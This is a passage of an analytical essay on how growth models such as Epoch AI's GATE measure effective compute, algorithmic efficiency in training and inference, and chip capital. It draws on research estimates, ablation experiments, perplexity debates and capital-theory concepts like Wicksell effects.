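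*GATE* uses a single index of software efficiency, S, for both training and inference. If S rises 2.8-fold in a year, as training efficiency did, the model understates inference by a factor of 4.4 after one year and about 20 after two. By then it would show 50 digital workers where the same chips could run 1,000. If S rises 12.5-fold, as inference efficiency did, the model overstates training. After a year, it would project that a training run with the same physical compute lets AI do an extra 16% of tasks, although the actual gain in training efficiency justifies only 7%. Averaging the two rates would still understate inference and overstate training.

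Part of the gap comes from hardware, because newer chips are better at inference than their rated speed suggests. By Li's estimates, capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the factor for rated speed in the year to mid-2026. If better hardware had the same effect in 2024, the software gain in inference would be about 7-fold rather than 12.5-fold.

Developers have also been training smaller models on more data, which lowers the price of inference at a given level of performance but requires more training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that models had been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that makes the best use of a training budget. If a growth model already lets training compute replace inference compute, counting the saving on inference as software progress would count it twice.

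Estimates of training efficiency also vary widely, and the choice of method explains much of the difference. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a more recent estimate, which implies that training efficiency grows more than sixfold a year. With that figure and the lower figure for inference, the gap between the two rates nearly disappears. Korinek and McKelvey's numbers are therefore better evidence that the rates can differ than of how much they differ.

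Some improvements also clearly help only one use. Letting a model propose several tokens at once makes generating text cheaper but doesn't help pre-training. A method that reaches the same finished model in half as many training steps halves the cost of training but doesn't change the cost of running the model. Neither improvement is capital-augmenting in the sense Fisher's theorem requires.

A modeller could keep a single stock of physical chips and use two software indices, one for chips used in training and one for chips used to run models. The quantity of effective compute would then depend on how the owners divide the chips between the two uses. Some growth models go further and treat several kinds of compute as separate from the start.

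### More AI researchers or better ones

The distinction also affects forecasts of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. In the supplement to their paper, Chan and colleagues use a single measure of software quality, A. They say it is unclear how A should weigh improvements in efficiency against improvements in capability, so they consider two cases.

In the first case, all software progress reduces the compute needed to run models. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI system needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. If AI were as good as expert researchers and needed about as much compute to run as today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Doubling inference efficiency would raise that to 40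 million researchers of the same ability.

In the second case, all software progress makes training more efficient. OpenAI could then train a more capable model with the same chips, but it would not have more copies. To put both cases into one equation, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is also worth twice as many researchers, and they describe this assumption as potentially questionable. The equation is

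yearly change in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the effective amount of research labour, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how quickly progress gets harder as the level of software, A, rises. Averaging published estimates for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If E doubles whenever A doubles, the growth rate of A rises by 31% with each doubling. Progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if nothing else held it back.

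That conclusion depends on how many researchers a doubling of training efficiency is worth. It could be worth less than twice as many researchers. With the same λ and β, progress accelerates only if a doubling is worth at least 1.65 times as many. Below that, each improvement comes more slowly than the last. The true value could also be higher than two, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one.

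The available estimates of λ and β come from data on training efficiency, but nobody knows how to convert a gain in training efficiency into a number of researchers. A gain in inference efficiency is simple to convert, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns for inference efficiency.

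## Adjusting compute for better algorithms

Estimates of how fast the compute needed to train AI has been falling range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Over ten years, algorithmic efficiency would rise about 59,000-fold at the low rate and ten-billion-fold at the high rate. A growth model that multiplies physical compute by one efficiency index needs a single rate. The estimates differ partly because data are limited and the estimates cover different things. But experiments also suggest that the gain from a new algorithm can depend on how much compute a developer has and which older algorithm is being replaced, in which case better data would not reduce the gain to a single number.

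### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare two training algorithms by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. "Algorithm" here means everything except compute, including the model's design, the training procedure and the balance between a larger model and more training text. Suppose an old algorithm needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance, and a new one needs 2 × 10²³. The compute-equivalent gain is 5, because the old algorithm needs five times as much compute.

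Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm uses C, the new one gets the same performance with

C / f(C)

If f(C) is the same for every training run, say 5, then one number describes the new algorithm, and a model such as *GATE* can use it as its index of software efficiency, S. Most published estimates assume this. But if f(C) is 5 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 50 at 10²⁴ FLOP, the number depends on the size of the training run.

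The result also depends on the measure of performance. Many studies use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Others use benchmark scores.

### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. They estimated the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

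Cunningham and colleagues compare this kind of estimate to the Solow residual in economics. The economist Robert Solow measured technical progress by taking the growth of output and subtracting what the growth of capital and labour could explain. AI researchers do the same with capability and compute. Suppose an old algorithm would need 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a newer model reached it with 10²¹. The residual is a factor of 100. It includes everything other than compute that improved the model, such as cleaner training data.

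The residual is accurate only if compute's contribution is estimated accurately. That contribution is hard to estimate because later models nearly always had both more compute and better algorithms. In 2025 Parker Whitfill argued that this correlation had biased the 2024 estimate, and that correcting for it might reduce the total gain attributed to algorithms by about a factor of ten. The yearly rate would then be closer to twofold than threefold.

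Researchers can avoid this problem by tracking what it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues mention that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. These figures are easier to interpret than a residual, but they describe levels of performance that leading developers passed long ago.

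### Estimates from benchmark scores

AI systems improve so quickly that a benchmark often becomes too easy within a year or two, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. Because many models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks, the researchers could estimate every capability and difficulty together, even for models that had no benchmark in common.

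They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed in size but used the same algorithms and data. They found enough data for only three families, all generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

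This estimate could be far off because k is uncertain. The first two Llama families imply annual gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, but Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Additional compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is from no gain to 50-fold a year.

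The estimated gain also depends on which models are followed. The most capable model of its time may not have the best algorithms, since its developer may have spent more. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest b, the annual gain was about 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

Cunningham and colleagues list two other estimates that cover the "entire stack", meaning all the work that goes into a model, not just pre-training. These are by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) and by Anson Ho (2026).

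| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Entire stack | 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Benchmark performance | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | Benchmark performance | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
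| Anson Ho (2026) | Entire stack | 10-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and kinds of training. Developers have made large gains since 2024 by training models to reason, and an estimate based on pre-training up to 2023 cannot include those gains. But the two estimates that cover the entire stack also differ nearly threefold. Cunningham and colleagues point out that compute figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain because developers rarely publish them.

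At *GATE*'s default settings, with physical compute held constant, a tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency lets AI do about another 15% of tasks each year, compared with about 7% for a threefold gain. The assumed rate can also reverse a conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Assuming a threefold yearly gain, they calculate that this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research effort by at least 15%. A rough calculation from a survey of Anthropic's engineers gives 9%, below the threshold. With a tenfold gain and everything else in the formula unchanged, the threshold would be about 7%, and 9% would be enough. This is not good evidence that such an acceleration has begun, because Cunningham and colleagues think the survey figure is very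 likely too high. Research inputs have probably also grown faster in recent years than the formula assumes.

### Testing algorithms one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since 2017. It had 3.6 million parameters, whereas today's large models have hundreds of billions or more. They then ran ablations, swapping one component at a time for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

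Most components made little difference. A newer way of representing word order improved efficiency by 44%, and a newer activation function, a formula the model applies to its intermediate results, improved it by 17%. Moving the step that rescales those results earlier in each layer improved efficiency by 87%. The choice of schedule for shrinking training updates changed efficiency by less than 5%.

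The combined gain was also smaller than the separate gains implied. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older versions of four components. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare swapping one old component into a modern model to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were not designed for that engine. Adding up the losses from such swaps would then exaggerate how much cars had improved.

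When they compared the modern Transformer with a pre-Transformer design, the total gain from everything they tested was 7.9-fold. They did not test three other improvements, for which published estimates give gains of about 2-fold from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, up to 3-fold from better data, and about 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied together, all these gains come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

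### A gain that grows with scale

The older design was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can refer directly to any earlier token in the passage it is processing. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer, and fitted the formula

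loss = 1.9 + a × (training compute)^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the same proportional increase in compute reduces the rest of the loss by a larger fraction for the Transformer.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute a little more than doubles its advantage. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the changes made since 2017 appear to give roughly the same gain at any scale.

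Gundlach and colleagues found a second gain that depends on scale, which comes from a better balance between model size and training text. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do some of each. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of the increase into size. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.4 times as large and train on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute, and they trained a model called Chinchilla this way. The 2020 advice gets further from the best balance as training runs grow, so switching to the 2022 advice saves a larger share of the compute in larger runs.

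Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that bring the same gain at any scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

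The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. Better data or many small untested improvements could explain the remaining 6.5-fold difference from the 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same calculation gives a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in a decade. If a university group doing small experiments and a company training a leading model had used the same algorithms in 2023, the company's gain since 2012 would have been 168 times as large as the group's. Because the gain depends on the scale of training, such algorithms do not multiply the output of every chip by the same factor, so they fail the capital-augmenting condition for adding machines together.

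### How firm the extrapolation is

The total of 3,360 depends on applying results from small models to much larger ones. The experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a generation older than the A100. The 2023 budget is about five orders of magnitude larger than 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is within the range of the experiments.

A small error in the exponents can therefore change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder test, which also changed the losses predicted for small models, gave a range from 17 to 2.16 million. The first test is more informative because it is consistent with the measured loss. Over eleven years, its range is equivalent to about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, compared with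 2.1-fold for the central estimate. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the logarithm of the total.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and have paid much less attention to scaling LSTMs, so the LSTM might have done better with more tuning. The gain from correcting the 2020 advice on model size is also partly hypothetical, because no one knows how many developers followed it.

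The largest omission is data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments, partly because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. They cite a study that found most older web datasets within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but reported a 10-fold gain from its own new dataset. Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If he is right, the experiments miss the main source of recent gains, and nobody knows whether those gains depend on scale.

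Counting operations also leaves out some improvements. Flash Attention, a way of organising a Transformer's calculations, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1, the same as for no improvement.

Despite these problems, we still can't safely assume that efficiency is independent of scale. Ho and colleagues assumed this in their benchmark study because they had too little data to test it. They noted that the compute needed for a given capability might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

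### Choosing a reference algorithm

When the gain from a new algorithm depends on scale, its growth rate also depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a developer uses the same Transformer for three years and raises training compute tenfold each year. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the Transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that each tenfold increase in compute doubles this advantage.

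| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| Efficiency relative to the LSTM | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Effective compute, LSTM as reference | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Efficiency relative to the first year's Transformer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective compute, Transformer as reference | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |

Although the developer has discovered no new algorithms, algorithmic efficiency doubles every year and effective compute grows 20-fold when the LSTM is the reference. If the Transformer is the reference instead, efficiency is constant and effective compute grows 10-fold.

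Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with more realistic numbers. They considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose training compute grows at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

Economists have a similar problem when they choose the base year of a price index. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output grew 24-fold in 2024 at start-of-year prices but only 14-fold at end-of-year prices. Many statistical offices now update their prices every year and link the yearly growth rates into a chain. An index of algorithms could work the same way, comparing each year's algorithm with the previous year's at the current scale of training. For the developer in the table, the chained index would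 correctly show no new discoveries.

But the comparison with prices has limits. The choice between reasonable base years usually affects only how fast an economy appears to have grown, but the choice of reference algorithm can determine whether we measure any progress at all. Chaining also obscures the fact that a developer who still used LSTMs would have gained much less from the same additional chips than one who used Transformers.

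The choice of reference algorithm also affects the formula for effective compute, C = Q × S. *GATE* assumes that doubling the chips, Q, doubles C at a given level of software. In the table, doubling physical compute doubles effective compute only when the Transformer is the reference. With the LSTM as the reference, it raises effective compute about 2.5-fold, because the Transformer's measured efficiency relative to the LSTM also rises with the size of the training run. The formula works only if the reference responds to scale in the same way as the algorithms now in use.

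A modeller can also make a mistake by combining figures that use different software baselines. GATE's requirement for automating every task, 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, is measured relative to the software of the model's starting year, so the matching growth rate must be too. A rate estimated from 2012 to 2023 includes the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which developers had completed before the starting year. Using that rate to project future progress assumes that another change of similar importance is coming.

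### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Cunningham and colleagues use an appendix to explore what scale dependence could mean for AI that improves itself. The usual model multiplies the level of algorithms, A, by training compute, T. Their alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of them.

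| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, a tenfold improvement in algorithms has no effect because compute has not grown. If the alternative were right, far better algorithms from automated researchers would not make AI more capable until someone built more data centres. The two models agree whenever algorithms and compute rise together, and compute has risen throughout the history of language models, so it is hard to tell from overall trends in capability which model is better.

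Cunningham and colleagues reply, in support of the faster scenario, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute. They had little reason to look for algorithms that work best with a fixed amount. If chips became scarce, or if someone instructed an AI system to improve itself on existing hardware, research might turn towards small-scale efficiency and succeed. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the kind of progress people make depends on what is scarce or valuable.

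The training time needed to match GPT-2, a fixed and fairly modest target, fell by an average of about 2.5-fold a year. This gives the reply some support, because it shows that people can make rapid progress on small training runs when they try. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, got less encouraging results when it had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. People were still making progress at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer agents may do better.

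Even if algorithms for small training runs exist, others can be harder to discover because their benefits grow with scale. Researchers usually test ideas on small models first, where such an algorithm may look unimpressive or even harmful, so they may never try it on a large model. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as reduce the gains from known ones.

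### New abilities and cheaper old ones

Epoch AI's *GATE* paper acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how that progress differs across scales. The measure also combines two kinds of improvement. A new algorithm may do an old task with a tenth of the compute, or it may do something that earlier systems could not.

The compute-equivalent gain is straightforward for the first kind but may be undefined for the second. Suppose the old algorithm stops improving at 60% on some test, however much compute a developer uses, and the new algorithm reaches 80%. No multiple of the old algorithm's compute would match that, so f(C) is undefined at 80%. Gundlach and colleagues informally describe this case as requiring infinite compute.

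Growth models such as Davidson's avoid infinite values of effective compute by assuming that old algorithms could match new ones if given enough compute. This assumption is reasonable for the moderate gains that researchers have measured. It is much harder to check for AI that could do all cognitive tasks, because nobody can afford to test whether 2020 algorithms would reach that level with 10³⁶ FLOP.

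### Whether perplexity tracks capability

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how good a proxy loss is for capability. They were discussing limits on AI development, but the question also matters for effective compute, because many estimates of algorithmic efficiency use loss to measure performance.

Perplexity expresses loss on another scale. A perplexity of 2 means a model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. On this view, the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from learning to predict or compress a huge body of data, and other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

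OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. More compute and better algorithms can both lower perplexity, so this trend alone does not give a rate of algorithmic progress.

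Kaplan (2026), the lead researcher on the 2020 scaling paper, replied for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, lists the losses of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

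| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores lower than both o1 and o3, so loss and score rank the models differently. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

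An efficiency index based on loss would show almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. If Anthropic's index has the same scale, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is equivalent to using roughly 30 times as much compute. Some of that gain came from the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning rather than from better algorithms, but it would be a serious error to count the whole gain as zero.

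In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how common such gains are among open-weight reasoning models. Among models whose pre-trained versions had the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores across all open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov acknowledges that leading companies' private models might differ. If they do not, loss does not reflect about half of recent progress, which would help to explain why estimates for the entire stack tend to be higher than those for pre-training.

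Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides words into more tokens than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers perplexity per token without making the model better. Developers could also manipulate the number. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would be high.

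Benchmark indices include the effects of reinforcement learning, and the way a company divides words into tokens does not distort them. But their results depend on which tests researchers include, and Ho and colleagues' collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Claude models did better at coding there, and worse at a test involving images, than their overall capability predicted. A different mix of tests could therefore change the ranking of models and the measured rate of algorithmic progress.

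## Where prices and interest rates return

For a given set of chips, a count of operations does not change with the interest rate. But firms consider interest when they decide how heavily to train a model, which chips to buy and when to scrap them, so interest rates can still affect how many operations they use. Growth models also use monetary data directly, because modellers take several starting values from spending, wages and the value of other capital.

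### The two Wicksell effects

The interest rate can change a measured quantity of capital in two ways, which economists call Wicksell effects, after Knut Wicksell. Joan Robinson introduced the term in 1953, according to Kurz's encyclopedia entry *Wicksell Effects*. In the price effect, as Cohen and Harcourt define it, the machines stay the same and only their value changes. In the real effect, firms switch to another method of production and so use different machines.

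The price effect explains why a machine that earned 100 a year for ten years was worth 772 at 5% interest but 614 at 10%. Measuring capital in FLOP/s removes this effect. The real effect remains, as a made-up example shows.

A developer can offer the same service for five years with either a heavily trained model that is cheap to run or a lightly trained model that is expensive to run. The table lists operations in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each unit costs $1 million throughout, and the developer pays for running the model at the end of each year.

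| | Heavily trained model | Lightly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Training, now | 100 | 40 |
| Running, each year for five years | 10 | 25 |
| Total operations | 150 | 165 |
| Present cost at 5% interest ($ million) | 143 | 148 |
| Present cost at 10% interest ($ million) | 138 | 135 |

The heavily trained model is cheaper at an interest rate of 5%, the lightly trained one is cheaper at 10%, and they cost the same at about 7.9%. Customers get the same service either way, but the developer uses 10% more operations at the higher rate. Anyone who divided output by operations would conclude that software had become 9% less efficient, although no algorithm had changed.

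The difference is this large partly because the developer has only two options. Epoch AI's formula for trading training compute against inference compute allows any mix. With its constant m at 1, total operations are lowest when training takes half of them. If the developer runs the model evenly over five years, the cheapest mix puts 46% into training at 5% interest and 43% at 10%, and even the latter uses only 1% more operations than the minimum. Falling chip prices matter more, because they also make it cheaper to postpone computation. If the price of an operation falls by a fifth each year and interest is 10%, the cheapest mix puts only 30% into training and uses 9% more operations than the minimum.

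The example in the table has a single switch point. The heavily trained model costs 60 more at the start and 15 less in every later year, so a higher interest rate always makes it less attractive relative to the other model. Cohen and Harcourt describe a case with two switch points, which the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1966. One way of making champagne takes 7 units of labour two periods before the wine is ready. Another takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. The first method is cheaper below 50% interest, the second between 50% and 100%, and the first again above 100%. Economists call this reswitching, and because of it they cannot always use the interest rate to rank methods by capital intensity. For two AI models to reswitch, the difference in their costs would have to change sign at least twice, for example if one cost more at the start, less in the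 middle and more again at the end.

Kurz explains that neither Wicksell effect has a guaranteed direction. In textbook theory, firms use less capital when the interest rate rises, but in the table a higher rate leads to more computation.

Comparing two interest rates is also different from changing the rate partway through, a distinction Robinson thought economists often overlooked. If the rate rises from 5% to 10% just after the developer has finished the heavily trained model, the 100 units are already spent. Keeping that model costs 10 a year, while replacing it costs 40 now and 25 a year, so the developer keeps it. The higher rate affects only later models.

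The two effects are easy to separate here because both models use identical operations. Pasinetti (1979), in *Wicksell Effects and Reswitchings of Technique in Capital Theory*, argued that economists cannot in general separate price changes from physical changes. The same difficulty would arise with chips if a change in the interest rate led a firm to replace H20s with H100s. The size of the physical change would depend on how many H20s count as one H100, which varies with the job.

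### The price of chips and the value of other capital

*GATE* converts investment into compute using H, the capacity that a dollar buys, so its stock of compute depends on the price of chips. The paper gives an H100 price of about $30,000 in its main text and $40,000 in an appendix, and both round to the same H. But the $200 billion that *GATE* assumes for initial annual investment would buy 6.7 million H100s at the lower price and 5 million at the higher one. Nvidia's price also includes a profit margin, which depends on competition and demand as well as on what the chip can do. Researchers can avoid this problem for existing chips by counting them, as Epoch AI does in its sales data, but they still need to forecast prices to forecast future capacity.

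Epoch AI calculated GATE's dollar value for ordinary capital, $450 trillion, by dividing the world's yearly saving, about $27 trillion, by a depreciation rate of 6%. A rate of 5% would have given $540 trillion for the same buildings and machines. Epoch AI allows a range from $200 trillion to $1 quadrillion.

An error in this starting figure matters less than it might seem, because a modeller can adjust general productivity so that the model still matches the world's actual output. GATE also doesn't revalue ordinary capital as the simulation runs. Its single kind of output can become consumption, chips or ordinary capital, so a unit of ordinary capital always costs the same amount of output, apart from the extra cost of investing quickly. Swan's Meccano sets also had a constant price, so both models rule out the price Wicksell effect by assumption. In a real economy, AI could make some machines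 much cheaper relative to others, which would change the total value of capital for reasons unrelated to how much the machines can do.

### Depreciation and loss of value

A chip can lose value without losing any speed. *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (Whelan, 2002) illustrates this with a light bulb that works at full power for exactly ten years. Someone who bought one such bulb in each of the last ten years has ten bulbs' worth of light. At zero interest, the ten bulbs are worth only as much as 5.5 new ones, because most have used up part of their life. At 10% interest, they are worth about 6.3 new ones, because buyers care less about the distant years that an old bulb lacks. Economists call the value of such a collection the wealth stock and its output capacity the productive stock, and only the productive stock belongs in a production function.

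Whelan argued that official US statistics on computers counted obsolescence as physical wear. Their depreciation rates came from studies of second-hand prices and were too high to reflect physical wear. The studies covered IBM equipment from a period when IBM guaranteed to repair or replace worn parts, so owners should have lost almost nothing to wear. Whelan concluded that most of the fall in value came from buyers expecting the machines to become obsolete. Correcting for this raised the estimated stock of working computers and their contribution to growth. US productivity growth was higher in 1996–1998 than in the previous twenty years, and after the correction, computer use and faster productivity growth in computer manufacturing together accounted for all of the increase.

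*GATE* gives both physical failure and obsolescence as reasons for losing 30% of compute each year, but only failure reduces the number of operations that chips can perform. The 30% figure comes from failures in the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 18,688 graphics chips lasted an average of 2.8 years. Replacement chips installed in 2017 lasted considerably longer, so 30% may be too high for newer hardware. If spending stayed constant and hardware improved at GATE's initial rate, losing 10% a year instead of 30% would make the physical stock about 50% larger. Raising the rate to account for obsolescence would understate the physical stock, because it would exclude operations that the chips could still perform.

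Companies' accounts don't establish how long chips last. Fortune (2025) reported that investors were worried about whether the largest cloud companies were depreciating their AI chips correctly. When Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment to five years, it said the change would reduce its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, even though the equipment could do as much as before.

### When firms scrap working chips

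Obsolescence can still reduce the stock in use, because firms eventually switch off working chips. In Whelan's model, a firm retires a computer once the computer earns less than it costs to support. These costs can be large. In 1998, firms spent $2.30 on IT staff and consultants for every $1 of hardware.

The cost of running an old AI chip can include the lost chance to run a new one. Princeton CITP's note *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that once Nvidia's Blackwell chips are widely available, H100s will be uneconomic in data centres with limited power, whatever their rental price. Each kilowatt used by an H100 could instead power a newer chip that does more computation with it.

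The interest rate affects this choice. In another made-up example, a data centre has no spare power, and its old chips earn $10,000 a year per kilowatt. New chips would earn $20,000 a year per kilowatt, but they cost $40,000 per kilowatt and last five years. Spread evenly over five years, that cost is $9,240 a year at 5% interest and $10,550 at 10%. Replacing the old chips gains $760 a year per kilowatt at 5% and loses $550 at 10%. If the new chips also perform twice as many operations per kilowatt, the data centre has twice as much capacity at 5% as at 10%. This is a real Wicksell effect in the direction expected in textbook theory.

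*The Business Cycle, Financial Performance, and the Retirement of Capital Goods* found the same pattern in data on when firms retired older capital goods. They were much more likely to do so when the cost of capital was low, and the prices of other inputs also influenced their decisions.

Recent rents show that a chip's working life also depends on demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that H100s can still offer the best training performance for the price, which keeps demand for them high. In an index that Sarı compiles for the research firm AIMultiple, the median advertised rent for chips released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For chips released before 2020, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of advertised chips changes from month to month, so these figures do not track identical machines.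 But they suggest that a shortage has kept some ageing chips useful for longer than we would predict from engineering data alone.

GATE removes the same share of chips each year, regardless of how much they could earn. This keeps prices out of its stock of compute, but GATE therefore cannot represent firms keeping old chips during a shortage or scrapping them early to free up power.

### Money in the measurement of tasks

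Spending also influences the starting point for automation in *GATE*. Nobody can directly count the share of tasks that computers already do, so Epoch AI looked for the share at which compute spending in the model matched real-world spending. Compute spending had risen to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which implied that computers could do about 10% of tasks. Epoch AI also cites a separate study of automation between 1987 and 2017 that gave a similar figure.

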